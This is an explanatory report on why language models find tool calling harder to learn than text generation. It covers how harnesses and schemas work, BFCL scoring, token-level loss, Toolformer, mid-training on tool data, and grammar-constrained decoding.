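# Why tool use is harder for language models to learn than text generation

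## What does a language model do when it calls a tool?

Tool use is a language model's ability to have other software run at its request. On its own, a language model only produces text, so it cannot check today's air fares or change a booking. But it can write a request in an agreed format, which is known as a tool call. Another program, the harness, picks the tool call out of the text, runs the requested software (the tool) and returns the result. Many tools are APIs (application programming interfaces), which are sets of requests that one program accepts from another.

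Tool use is also called "tool calling" or "function calling". *Tool calling* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to two research papers, ReAct (October 2022) and Toolformer (February 2023), and to 13 June 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it to developers as a product. AI agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps, depend on it.

### How a model learns to produce text

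A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Even models trained for chat only continue a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*.

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all t. The result is a base model, which continues documents of any kind but does not reliably act as an assistant.

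Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same objective to a much smaller set of chosen examples, which the model learns to reproduce token by token. SFT on requests paired with good responses is called instruction tuning. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable. This requires no example outputs.

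### One request from start to finish

Suppose a traveller types: "Find me a flight from Lisbon to Berlin on 12 March for under €150." The developer of the travel assistant has supplied one invented tool, `search_flights(origin, destination, date, max_price)`. Its tool schema is a description that software can read, here in JSON, a text notation for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "search_flights",
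  "description": "Lists flights on one day between two airports.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "origin": {"type": "string", "description": "Three-letter airport code"},
      "destination": {"type": "string", "description": "Three-letter airport code"},
      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "max_price": {"type": "number", "description": "In euros"}
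    },
    "required": ["origin", "destination", "date"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The harness sends this schema along with the traveller's message. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's servers insert such definitions into the system message, the instructions at the head of the conversation, in a syntax the model was trained on. The definitions therefore use up input space like any other text. The model does not receive the code behind the tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this for its Claude models, which receive the schema and later the result.

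Generation then begins, and the first tokens settle whether this will be prose or a call. By default, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the conversation. Here it writes a marker that opens a tool call, and then the call, which reaches the developer in roughly this form:

```json
{"name": "search_flights",
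 "arguments": {"origin": "LIS", "destination": "BER",
               "date": "2027-03-12", "max_price": 150}}
```

The raw tokens of a tool call may look different from JSON. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes the mechanism as crude, because the model writes calls in the same stream as all its other output, with special marker tokens to set them apart. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) reconstructs Anthropic's unpublished format as something like XML, with JSON inside it only for nested values. Google's open model Gemma 4 uses a format that isn't JSON. An example in Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4* shows the model writing the word "call", the function's name and the arguments in braces, with its own marker in place of quotation marks.

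The tool has not run yet. The harness parses the call, checks it against the schema, queries the airline database and adds the output to the conversation as text, with an identifier that links it to the call. The database might return two flights, one at 07:40 for €128 and one at 17:05 for €141. The model then receives the whole conversation again, including its own call and the result. It may write an answer for the traveller or another call, and the harness repeats the cycle until the model responds without a call. If a call is faulty, the model receives an error message instead of a result. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will then try two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

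The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how a harness communicates with a tool. Before MCP, Rijo writes, every application needed its own connector for every service. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. A harness sends an MCP server a `tools/list` request to get its tools' schemas, and a `tools/call` request, with a name and arguments, to run a tool. In the 28 July 2026 version, each request contains all the information needed to handle it, so any copy of a server can respond. According to the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

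MCP does not standardize the design of individual tools, so one airline's server may name an argument `origin` while another's names it `from_airport`. It also does not specify the tokens a model uses to write its calls. If anything, because MCP makes tools easier to connect, a model has to handle more schemas that were not in its training data.

### The same request answered in words

The traveller would accept many different answers, such as "There are two, at 07:40 for €128 and at 17:05 for €141" or "Your cheapest option leaves at 07:40". A misspelled "Berlin" would not matter, because a person can overlook small mistakes and ask again when something is unclear.

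The call leaves much less room for variation. The origin has to be `LIS`, since the schema requires an airport code, and the program that receives the call acts on whatever values it contains. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to choose the cheapest adequate model for each tool call, illustrates the risk with a user who wants to buy 150 shares. Writing "Sell" instead of "Buy" would do the opposite of what the user wanted, and writing 1500 instead of 150 would commit ten times the money.

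This is a difference of degree. Tool calls can also vary to some extent and still be correct. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of three independent sales-tax calculations, which can come in any order and can name the state as "Illinois" or "IL". Some details in prose also have to be exact, since even a well-written sentence misleads a traveller if it gives a price of €128 as €182.

A small target also isn't necessarily hard to learn. For most of the call above, the model only has to copy the function and argument names from the schema and follow a fixed pattern of punctuation. It has to work out the argument values and whether to produce the opening marker, which commits it to making a call.

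The request may not contain the information needed to fill in those values. Our traveller gave no year, so the model can only write 2027 if the prompt includes today's date. Test data often has the same gap. When Agarwal and colleagues cleaned ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversational test entries, they had to add a missing year, or month and year, to 85 of them because nothing in the conversation supported the date in the official answer.

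### Four levels of success

A tool call can succeed or fail at four levels, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion about how well models use tools.

| Level | What it requires | A failure with `search_flights` |
|---|---|---|
| The call parses | Software can read its structure | The closing brace is missing |
| The call fits the schema (a valid call) | Known tool, known arguments, right types, nothing required left out | The call adds `"cabin": "economy"`, which the schema does not allow |
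| The call is correct | Right tool and right values, at a point where a call is wanted | Origin and destination are swapped |
| The task is done | The user's request is met | The search finds two flights and the model tells the traveller there are none |

A harness can test the first two levels mechanically, but not the third. A search from Berlin to Lisbon is a valid call, and only someone who knows what the traveller wanted can tell whether it is the wrong one. The third level also includes deciding when to call. Answering a question about baggage rules requires no flight search, and if a request lacks a date, the model should ask the traveller for one. Not calling in such cases is known as abstention, and it can be the right response even when a valid call is easy to write.

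Current models still sometimes fail at the second level. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* lists invented parameters and values outside the permitted set among common problems. In July 2026 Ronacher reported that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes added made-up fields such as `requireUnique` to calls for the file-editing tool of Pi, a coding harness, and that Pi rejected those calls. The replacement text was correct in every invalid call that Ronacher inspected. When Ronacher continued one user's session, the failure occurred about 20% of the time. It disappeared with strict mode, which blocks tokens that would break the schema (grammar-constrained decoding).

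A call that fails at a lower level does not always make the task fail. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, silently drops unknown fields, so an invalid call can still work. Models also recover from errors. When Agarwal and colleagues ran eight models on simulated multi-turn tasks, between 12% and 45% of each model's successful turns included at least one failed call. This kind of recovery depends on the failed call returning an error message and doing no damage, whereas the wrong share order would have gone through without an error.

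### How BFCL scores calls and tasks

Much of the evidence on tool use comes from one test, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), so its scoring rules matter. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) present it in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* as a test of single calls, several calls at once, abstention and longer tasks. An item has a question, one or more schemas and a reference answer. In a sample reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, the user describes a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference answer is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

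BFCL checks most single-turn items without running the model's call. Its checker parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, the structure a parser builds from code, and compares the function name and the arguments' names, types and values with a reference. The reference lists the accepted values for each argument to allow for some variation. This method takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It can test for the third level, a correct call, only to the extent that the lists of accepted values are complete.

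They are not quite complete. Agarwal and colleagues wrote a more tolerant checker and ran it alongside BFCL's on the same outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat for 2,351 single-turn BFCL entries. Accuracy was 84.1% under BFCL's checker and 86.7% under theirs. On xLAM-60K, a set of 60,000 entries from outside BFCL, the figures were 17.4% and 82.3%. BFCL's checker rejected lists in a different order, arguments omitted because the default was already right, and "15 June" where the reference had "15th June". A gap of two or three points is tolerable on BFCL itself, but a low score from the same checker on another dataset may be very weak evidence about the model.

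Multi-turn items need another method, because many sequences of calls can reach the same end. BFCL simulates an environment, such as a file system or a stock-trading account, and runs the model's calls in it. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes the rules for the 800 multi-turn items in the current version, V4. The user's messages are scripted, and each turn has a reference sequence of calls. After every turn, the checker compares the state of the model's simulated environment with the state that the reference calls produce. It also checks that the model's calls so far have returned every value that the reference calls returned. A turn fails if the reference includes a call there and the model makes none, and one failed turn fails the whole item. BFCL is therefore stricter than descriptions of it as a comparison of final states suggest.

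This comes closer to the fourth level, a finished task, but it marks some good work as failed. A model can fail an item by completing a step one turn earlier than the script expects, and Liu and Han found one item that failed because the model wrote "32.0 PSI" where the reference had "32 PSI". They also identified 31 items with defects, mostly errors in the reference answer. For *Forethought*, a system for checkable reasoning, three annotators spent about 89 hours on failed cases from BFCL and other tests and also found a recurring class of functionally correct outputs. *Forethought* (2026) does not state that these annotators were independent of the system's developers, so its corrected scores deserve some caution.

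The largest gap in BFCL's multi-turn scoring concerns when a model should hold off on calling a tool. In one item, the user wants to buy 100 shares at $150 but does not name the company. The reference has no call for that turn, and the checker skips it. A model gets no credit for asking which company the user means, and it loses credit for guessing only if the guess spoils a later turn. BFCL's maintainers removed a check for such turns in November 2024, eight days after adding it. Multi-turn BFCL scores are therefore evidence of how well a model carries out instructions, but poor evidence of whether it knows when not to act.

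### The claim that tool use is harder to learn

This report examines the claim that language models have more trouble learning to make correct tool calls than learning to write good text. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this claim in *ToolLLM*. They wrote that open models such as LLaMA could follow instructions but used tools badly, and they attributed this to instruction tuning, which "largely focuses on basic language tasks but ignores the tool-use domain". To fix this, they fine-tuned a model on examples that covered thousands of real APIs.

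That diagnosis is out of date. Developers now commonly train chat models for tool use, according to Hugging Face's *Tool use*, and Anthropic reports having optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with a few standard tools, such as file editing. The 2023 diagnosis was also a fairly weak form of the claim that tool use is harder to learn. Qin and colleagues described ChatGPT as excellent with tools, which suggests that open models lacked practice but doesn't settle whether calls are harder than prose for a model trained on plenty of both.

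The stronger version concerns models that have had the practice, and the results from BFCL's own developers are mixed. Patil and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models excelled at single calls, but that memory, decisions that depend on changing circumstances and long sequences of steps remained open problems. By then, the best models had largely learned to write one correct call to a clearly described tool.

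## Why does training on text not by itself teach tool calling?

Pretraining text contains a lot about tools. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list developer documentation, manuals, code repositories and API specifications in *MidTool*, but add that most of this material never takes the form of a clean demonstration. A manual may explain what `search_flights` does, but it rarely shows a traveller's request, then the schema, then the call that meets the request. A model can therefore know what an API is and what JSON looks like without having practised turning a request into a call.

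Developers give models practice at calling tools by fine-tuning them on example calls. But this supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective of pretraining, and a model can score well on that objective even when most of its calls are wrong.

### What a low loss can hide

During training, developers usually average the loss over tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens counted in the average, and the logarithm is natural. Text that the model did not write can have a weight of zero. *AgentTune* (2026), a training framework for tool-using agents, excludes tool results this way because the model has to write calls, not predict what a database will return. Within a call, the plain average gives the airport code the same weight as the closing brace.

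*SimpleTool* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for making tool calls faster, describes a typical call as about 30 tokens that vary widely in how hard they are to predict. The function name and argument values, which determine whether the call is correct, are harder to predict than the punctuation and copied argument names. They probably make up a minority of the tokens. For a related task, extracting information from text into JSON, *TAB-PO* (2026) found that the tokens that determined whether an answer was correct made up about 20% of the output in one dataset and 13% in another.

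A model can predict tokens well on average and still get most tool calls wrong. Suppose a hypothetical call has 30 tokens, and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.999 on the 24 structural tokens and 0.8 on the six that decide what the call does. The mean loss is −(24 ln 0.999 + 6 ln 0.8)/30, or about 0.045, which corresponds to a typical probability of 96% per token. But every token must be right for the call to be right, and the chance of that is 0.999²⁴ × 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

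| Probability of each deciding token | Mean loss | Chance that the whole call is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.045 | 26% |
| 0.90 | 0.022 | 52% |
| 0.95 | 0.011 | 72% |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 92% |

On a graph of training loss, the whole of this table would look like a flat line near zero.

These percentages assume that only one call is acceptable and that the software draws each token at random according to its probability. If the software instead always takes the likeliest token, the call in the first row comes out right every time, since no other token can be likelier than one with probability 0.8. Suppose that in another call the correct token has probability 0.999 everywhere except at the airport code, where a wrong code has probability 0.5 and the right one 0.4. Always taking the likeliest token gets this call wrong every time, even though its mean loss is about 0.03, which is lower than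 in the first row.

Losses on prose are much higher than on tool calls but do less harm. *HobbyLM* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan, 2026) reports a 500M-parameter model whose loss on held-out web text was 3.03 after pretraining, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% for the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning on chat ended at a loss of 1.50, or about 22%. Much of the remaining probability goes to other acceptable words. After "Your cheapest option", a traveller would accept "leaves", "departs" or "is", so a model that divides its probability among them has a high loss but can still write a good answer. A tool call has only one acceptable continuation after `"origin": "`.

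Lowering the loss always makes the right call more likely, because the loss summed over a call is exactly the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole call. The easy tokens don't outweigh the hard ones either. In the first row of the table, the six deciding tokens account for 98% of the loss. But a low average loss is poor evidence that the model has learned to make correct calls.

### Format first, reasoning last

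In *Agent-FLAN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model family from 2023, on agent tasks and measured the training loss separately for each ability. The model learned to follow the format fastest. It took longer to learn to choose a function and fill in its arguments, and it was slowest to learn to reason about the next step.

They then halved the training data for one ability at a time. On T-Eval, a test of tool use, the model scored 64.9 with all the data, 63.8 with half the reasoning data and 65.9 with half the format data. This may be because the model had already learned the format. But the differences are small, and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, halving the format data lowered the score slightly.

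Chen and colleagues blamed the format of the data for part of the problem. Their agent examples used the ReAct layout, which labels each thought, action and action input and often puts the input in JSON. They argued that this was too different from the conversations the model had been trained on, so it learned the layout at the expense of the reasoning. When they rewrote the examples as ordinary multi-turn dialogue, its T-Eval score rose from 61.8 to 64.9. The gain probably didn't come from the amount of data. The rewriting nearly doubled the training tokens, from 19.2 to 37.3 million, but a later mixture with more weight on reasoning scored 66.3 with only 18.1 million.

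They give two losses, 0.54 and 0.04, as a sign that the model overfits to format, but it is unclear what these losses measure. Their text contrasts formatted data, which reaches a low loss, with "content loss", which stays high. According to the caption of the same graph, the losses are for two datasets, ReAct examples from ToolBench (the training set of *ToolLLM*) and normal conversation from Flan 2022. If the caption is right, the figures show only that agent data is more predictable than conversation, which the repeated layout alone would produce, and not that the model learned the format at the expense of the content.

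The experiment is also dated. Chen and colleagues suspected that Llama 2's pretraining had included little agent data. A current model that has already been trained on tool calls in its own chat format may gain much less from the same rewriting.

### Counting the deciding tokens more

If a few tokens decide whether a call is right, training can give them more weight. *AgentTune* doubles the weight of whole calls, on the grounds that a malformed call is a worse failure than imprecise prose. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan and colleagues weighted the parts of a call separately when training their 500M-parameter model, multiplying the loss by 3 on names, 2 on values and 1.5 on argument keys. The share of calls that exactly matched the reference rose from 38.5% to 39.5%, with grammar-constrained decoding in both cases.

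On a test of 400 examples, that is four more correct calls, which could easily be chance. The worked example also suggests that the gain would be small. The deciding tokens already produce nearly all of the loss within a call, so giving them extra weight changes the balance very little.

Santhanalakshmi Ganesan and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their conclusion that cleaner data mattered more. After training on a larger combined dataset, the model matched 59.0% of calls on a new test set but scored 37.3% on the original one, slightly lower than before. They acknowledge that most of the difference in scores between datasets comes from how hard each test is.

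Weighting has more to work with when the model reasons in text before it calls. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FunReason*, built 60,000 training examples in which the reasoning averaged 351 tokens and the call 31. The call therefore supplied only about 8% of the tokens in the average, and reasoning tokens, unlike braces, stay hard to predict. They took the mean loss of each part separately and combined the two with adjustable weights:

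L = α · L(reasoning) + β · L(call), with α + β = 1

Accuracy rose as α increased from 0.1, then fell again. The plain average corresponds to an α above 0.9, which is past the best point. On single-turn BFCL items, the full method raised a 7B model from 81.9% to 83.7% and a 3B model from 73.0% to 74.6%. Not all of that gain comes from the weights, because the method also includes a second round in which the model trains on corrected versions of its own outputs.

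Ordinary SFT taught the 7B model to call tools slightly less well than the full method did, and it harmed the model's programming ability much more. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 86.6% to 47.0% after ordinary SFT on the same data, but only to 84.1% with the full method.

*Omne-R1* (2025), a system for answering questions in several steps, also lowers the weight of reasoning tokens, so that long reasoning does not make arguments less accurate. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) applies weighting to RL by multiplying the reward on argument values by 1.5 or 3. This helped with one common training algorithm, GRPO, but made another, PPO, unstable. Weighting seems to help only modestly, by a point or two where anyone has measured it.

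### Toolformer: putting calls into ordinary text

Another approach is to leave the loss alone and change the text. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, did this at Meta with GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and a collection of web pages. They used the next-token loss itself to decide which calls were worth learning:

1. **Sample.** They showed the model a few examples of calls to one tool and had it insert similar calls into a passage. The model's own probability of opening a call determined the positions, and at each of the likeliest ones it wrote several candidates.
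2. **Run.** They executed every candidate and recorded the result as text.
3. **Filter.** They measured the loss on the words that followed, with the call and its result in front of the passage (L⁺). They compared it with L⁻, the lower of the losses with no call and with a call but no result. A call survived only if L⁻ − L⁺ was at least a set threshold. Only the next five tokens counted, with falling weights, so a result had to help almost at once.
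4. **Fine-tune.** They trained the model on the same passages, now with the surviving calls in place, using the ordinary loss.

For instance, if a sentence says that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, the finished model can insert `Calculator(400 / 1400)` just before the percentage. The filter would tend to keep such a call in a training passage because the result, 0.29, makes "29%" much easier to predict.

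On three sets of statements with a missing fact, the model beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points. It also beat GPT-3, which had about 25 times as many parameters. So the next-token loss can teach tool use if someone first adds useful calls to the text.

Useful calls were scarce. At a threshold of 1.0, only 994 calculator examples remained after filtering, even though Schick and colleagues had considered only passages with at least three numbers. To get the trained model to use its tools more often, they also let it start a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, rather than only when it was the most likely.

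The method also avoids most of what makes tool use difficult today. It covers five fixed tools, and the model practises with each, so it never has to read an unfamiliar schema. The model makes at most one call per input. In the training data, each tool's calls came from a separate pass over the original text, so no call uses another's result. There is no user who might leave out a date or change their mind. The filter also keeps a call only if the result helps predict words already on the page. It would reject a call to cancel a flight, because cancelling a flight changes the world but makes no sentence on a web page easier to predict.

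### Writing a call and choosing the right one

*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) includes a comparison that bears on what makes a model start a tool call. It covers two small Spanish-language models for cybersecurity work that share an architecture and a token vocabulary. The smaller model, with 0.66 billion parameters, had a single round of pretraining on data that was about 65% code and technical text and only about 0.1% instructions and responses. The larger model, with 1.1 billion parameters, trained mostly on web prose and then had a separate tool-use phase of about 6 billion tokens.

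The larger model, which should have been better at calling tools, never wrote a well-formed call on six prompts from the tool-training data, while the smaller model wrote one every time. At the point where a call should start, the larger model gave the opening marker a probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. An earlier benchmark had scored the two almost equally, at 0.660 and 0.650, because answers earned credit whenever the right tool's name appeared in them, even in prose.

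The larger model had the habit earlier in its training. In the earliest surviving copy, the opening marker had a probability of 0.43. After 12,000 more steps on a mixture of 90% prose and 5% code, the probability was below one in a million. The few calls that the earliest copy wrote exactly matched training examples, so the prose seems to have erased a memorised habit rather than a general skill.

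Santillana suggests that training on code makes tool calls easy to learn because braces, colons and quoted names are common in code and rare in prose. Code also contains many examples of balanced brackets. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two models cannot prove it, because they differ in size, amount of training text and order of training as well as in the share of code.

The larger model learned the format after 2,202 steps of fine-tuning, which took about 3.3 hours on one rented GPU and used roughly a thousandth of the tokens of the training phase that had failed. The model's internal representation of the opening marker barely changed, but other parts of the network did. This suggests that the model already had a representation of the marker but lacked a way to produce it.

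Santillana then tested both models on new requests, with five tools to choose from and values, such as network addresses, that were not in the training data.

| Result | 0.66B model | 1.1B model after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a well-formed call when one is wanted | 99.4% | 100% |
| Chooses the right tool | 77.6% | 71.7% |
| Copies the new value correctly (four tools with fixed arguments) | 56.0% | 66.7% |
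| Passes overall | 42.8% | 53.6% |
| Answers a general question without a call | 35.4% | 60.4% |
| Answers without a call when a conceptual question mentions something like a command | 8.7% | 17.4% |

The smaller model's calls are almost always correctly formatted, but fewer than half do what the request requires. It also calls a tool for most questions that need none. One training example explicitly told the model not to call a tool, but it called one at all 15 points in training that Santillana checked. Pretraining had given it a strong tendency to start tool calls, largely regardless of the request.

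Fine-tuning the smaller model on tool data did not fix this. Its overall pass rate rose to 54.8%, but it then answered none of the 48 general questions without a call. Nearly every response in the tool data was a call, so the model learned to call more often and saw few examples of answering without one. These models are tiny by current standards, and most of the results come from a single training run, so the percentages are weak evidence about frontier models. The distinction is still useful, because the smaller model would have scored nearly full marks on a test that checked only the form of its calls.

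### Tool data before fine-tuning

Jiang and colleagues tested more directly whether reading about tools is enough. They worked with mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT in which developers continue next-token training on a smaller, selected body of text. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model different texts at this stage, followed by the same SFT on 100,000 tool-use examples. Here are the scores on version 3 of BFCL:

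| Mid-training text | Overall | Multi-turn items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 15.5% |
| Selected web pages, PDFs and code | 42.3% | 13.9% |
| A general-purpose mixture | 43.1% | 16.1% |
| The selected text plus synthetic tool data | 50.3% | 26.6% |

The selected text was rich in documentation, yet it helped no more than the general-purpose mixture and did not improve performance on multi-turn tasks. The large gain came only with synthetic examples. These included questions about choosing tools and arguments, as well as complete conversations with calls and results. The full mixture had about 20 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as the selected text alone, but quantity is unlikely to explain the difference because the general-purpose mixture was as large as the full mixture. Stronger models, including GPT-5, wrote the synthetic examples, so part of the gain may come from imitating them.

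*SynthTools* (2025) also found gains from mid-training on tool conversations, in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It compared these models with base models that had no mid-training, so it cannot separate the effect of tool data from that of extra training.

The benefit may shrink as models grow. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the full mixture added 10.5 points at 4 billion parameters but only 3.5 at 8 billion, although two sizes are not much to go on. The mixture also lowered BFCL's hallucination score, on which higher is better, from 60.5% to 57.0% in the smaller model and from 65.0% to 59.8% in the larger one, which resembles what Santillana saw. A later round of RL recovered most of that loss.

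## Can the required format be guaranteed?

Training can make a well-formed call very likely but not certain, because a language model gives some probability to every token, including those that break the format. Many providers therefore enforce the format while the model is writing, which lets them promise, with some exceptions, that a call will fit its schema. The promise does not always cover the tokens around the call, where mistakes can do a lot of damage.

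### What has to be right

A harness has to be able to read a call before it can run it, and each part of the call can go wrong in its own way:

| Part of the call | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Control tokens that mark where the call begins and ends | The opening marker is missing, so the harness treats the call as prose |
| Tool name | `search_flight` instead of `search_flights` |
| JSON syntax | There is no comma between two arguments |
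| Escaping of quotation marks and line breaks | A quotation mark inside a value ends the value early |
| Argument names | `from` instead of `origin` |
| Argument types | The text `"150"` instead of the number `150` |

Control tokens separate a tool call from other output. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025 for anyone to download, use the Harmony format. Each Harmony message has a header and a body, with control tokens between them and at both ends. The header assigns the message to one of three channels, for reasoning, tool calls or the final answer, and a call's header also names the tool as its recipient. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) describes a harness that reads the tool's name from the recipient field and parses the body as JSON. A misplaced control token can therefore make the harness read the wrong name.

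Escaping matters most for long values. JSON ends a string at the next quotation mark, so a quotation mark inside the string needs a backslash before it, and a line break must be written as `\n`. Airport codes contain neither, but a tool that edits programs receives long passages of code full of both. OpenAI lets developers avoid the problem with custom tools, which accept plain text instead of JSON.

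### Blocking forbidden tokens

Grammar-constrained decoding prevents most of these errors by limiting which tokens the software can pick. Before generation starts, the software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted call. It then repeats four steps for each token:

1. It works out the current position in the grammar from the text so far.
2. It sets the probability of every token that the grammar forbids at that position to zero. This is the mask.
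3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again (renormalisation).
4. It samples a token from them and moves to the next position.

For the `search_flights` call, the mask changes from position to position:

| The text so far ends with | Allowed next | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| `"arguments": {"` | The start of `origin` | `from`, `cabin` |
| `"origin": ` | A quotation mark | A digit |
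| `"origin": "` | Almost any text | Almost nothing |
| `"origin": "LIS"` | A comma | A closing brace, because two required arguments are missing |
| `"max_price": ` | The start of a number | A quotation mark |

Only `origin` can come first here because the OpenAI and Anthropic systems write arguments in a fixed order.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula for one step. If the grammar allows token xₜ, its new probability is

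p′(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Zₜ

and otherwise it is zero. Zₜ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Suppose that after `"max_price": ` the model gives 0.55 to `150`, 0.05 to `149`, 0.30 to a quotation mark and 0.10 to a euro sign. The mask removes the last two, so Zₜ is 0.60. The probability of `150` rises to 0.55/0.60, or about 92%, and that of `149` to about 8%.

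### How the mask can favour the wrong call

The mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid call, but not how likely the model is to complete that call, and this can distort the result. Suppose another traveller wants to leave from London, and the airline flies only from Lisbon (`LIS`) and London Stansted (`STN`), so the developer limits `origin` to those two codes. The model gives `L` a 90% probability of coming first, because both `London` and `LHR` (Heathrow) start with it, and gives `ST` 10%. It then gives `IS` only a 1% probability after `L`, but gives `N` 90% after `ST`.

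The first mask allows both `L` and `ST`, since each can begin a valid code. But the grammar allows only `IS` after `L`, so nine times out of ten the model produces `LIS`, and the search returns flights from Lisbon instead of London.

| Output | Model without a mask | With the mask | Whole valid outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| `LIS` | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
| `STN` | 9% | 10% | 91% |
| Anything else | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

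The last column shows what would happen if the software sampled complete outputs from the model and kept only the valid ones. The difference follows from the probability of a whole output. With masking, a valid output x has probability

p′(x) = p(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

and the product depends on the path that leads to x. It is 0.01 for `LIS` and 0.9 for `STN`, so masking multiplies the probability of `LIS` by 100 and that of `STN` by only about 1.1. Sampling whole valid outputs divides every p(x) by the same number, the total probability of all valid outputs (0.099 here), and so preserves the model's preferences among them.

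Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking never makes a valid output less likely, because no Zₜ is greater than 1. The probability of `STN`, for example, rises from 9% to 10%. But this increase helps the traveller little, since the model's relative probabilities for the valid outputs would have given `STN` 91%.

Grammar-aligned decoding tries to sample from the last column. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that doing this exactly is impractical because the software would need to know, at each step, the total probability of all the valid ways to finish. Existing methods approximate it, for instance by sampling many times and learning which openings rarely lead to valid outputs.

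The London figures are invented, and for most calls the distortion is probably much smaller, since a model trained on tool calls already gives most of its probability to valid tokens. Whether constraints lower accuracy in practice is disputed, but some odd behaviour in real systems looks like the same problem. OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but not a particular schema. If the prompt never asks for JSON, the model may write blank space until it reaches the token limit, according to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*. JSON allows blank space between elements, so a mask does not block it. OpenAI also warns that when developers supply their own grammars, the model may produce overly long or repetitive output that is valid but has the wrong meaning.

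### Checking afterwards and retrying

The simpler alternative is to let the model write freely, check the call against the schema and try again if it fails. If the harness repeats the same prompt each time, the accepted calls follow exactly the distribution that grammar-aligned decoding aims for. In the London example, though, only 9.9% of attempts are valid, so getting a valid code would take about ten attempts on average.

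Retrying takes much less computation when most calls are already valid. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found that 84.5% of the calls from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a valid format without enforcement. At that rate, retrying until a call passes takes about 1.18 attempts on average. In a separate test of the same model, a JSON constraint slowed generation by a factor of 1.19 to 1.27. The workloads differed, but the two methods added similar overhead. However, retries make some calls noticeably slower, and a harness that allows only a few attempts cannot guarantee a valid call. If the software always picks the most likely token, retrying an identical prompt will usually produce the same error.

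Many harnesses put the error message in the next prompt, which often makes a valid call more likely. Others repair the call. Ronacher found that Claude Code accepts alternative argument names and converts values to the right type. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) describes a file-viewing tool that does something similar for Grok 4.20. The model called the argument for the first line to display `lineStart`, `startLine` or `from_line`, so the harness looks for any argument that resembles a line number. Such repairs require guessing what the model meant, which is fairly safe for viewing a file but much riskier for placing a share order.

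### What strict modes promise

Strict modes are providers' versions of grammar-constrained decoding for tool calls. Anthropic promises in *Strict tool use* that arguments will match the schema and that the tool name will always be valid. For instance, if a booking tool requires a whole number of passengers, Claude will send `2`, not `"two"`. OpenAI promises that calls will reliably follow the schema and recommends leaving strict mode on.

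Both companies support only part of the JSON Schema standard. OpenAI makes every argument mandatory, so the developer of `search_flights` would have to make `max_price` required and allow it to be null. Anthropic permits optional arguments, but according to its *Structured outputs*, a request can have at most 24 across all strict schemas, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar. A request can also have at most 20 strict tools, which a harness connected to several MCP servers could easily exceed. Anthropic advises developers with many tools to use strict mode only for those where an invalid call would cause real problems.

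Grammars also take time to compile. According to AWS, Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock can take about 90 seconds for a new schema, and Anthropic limits compilation to 180 seconds. Both then keep the grammar for 24 hours, so the delay matters mainly when schemas change often.

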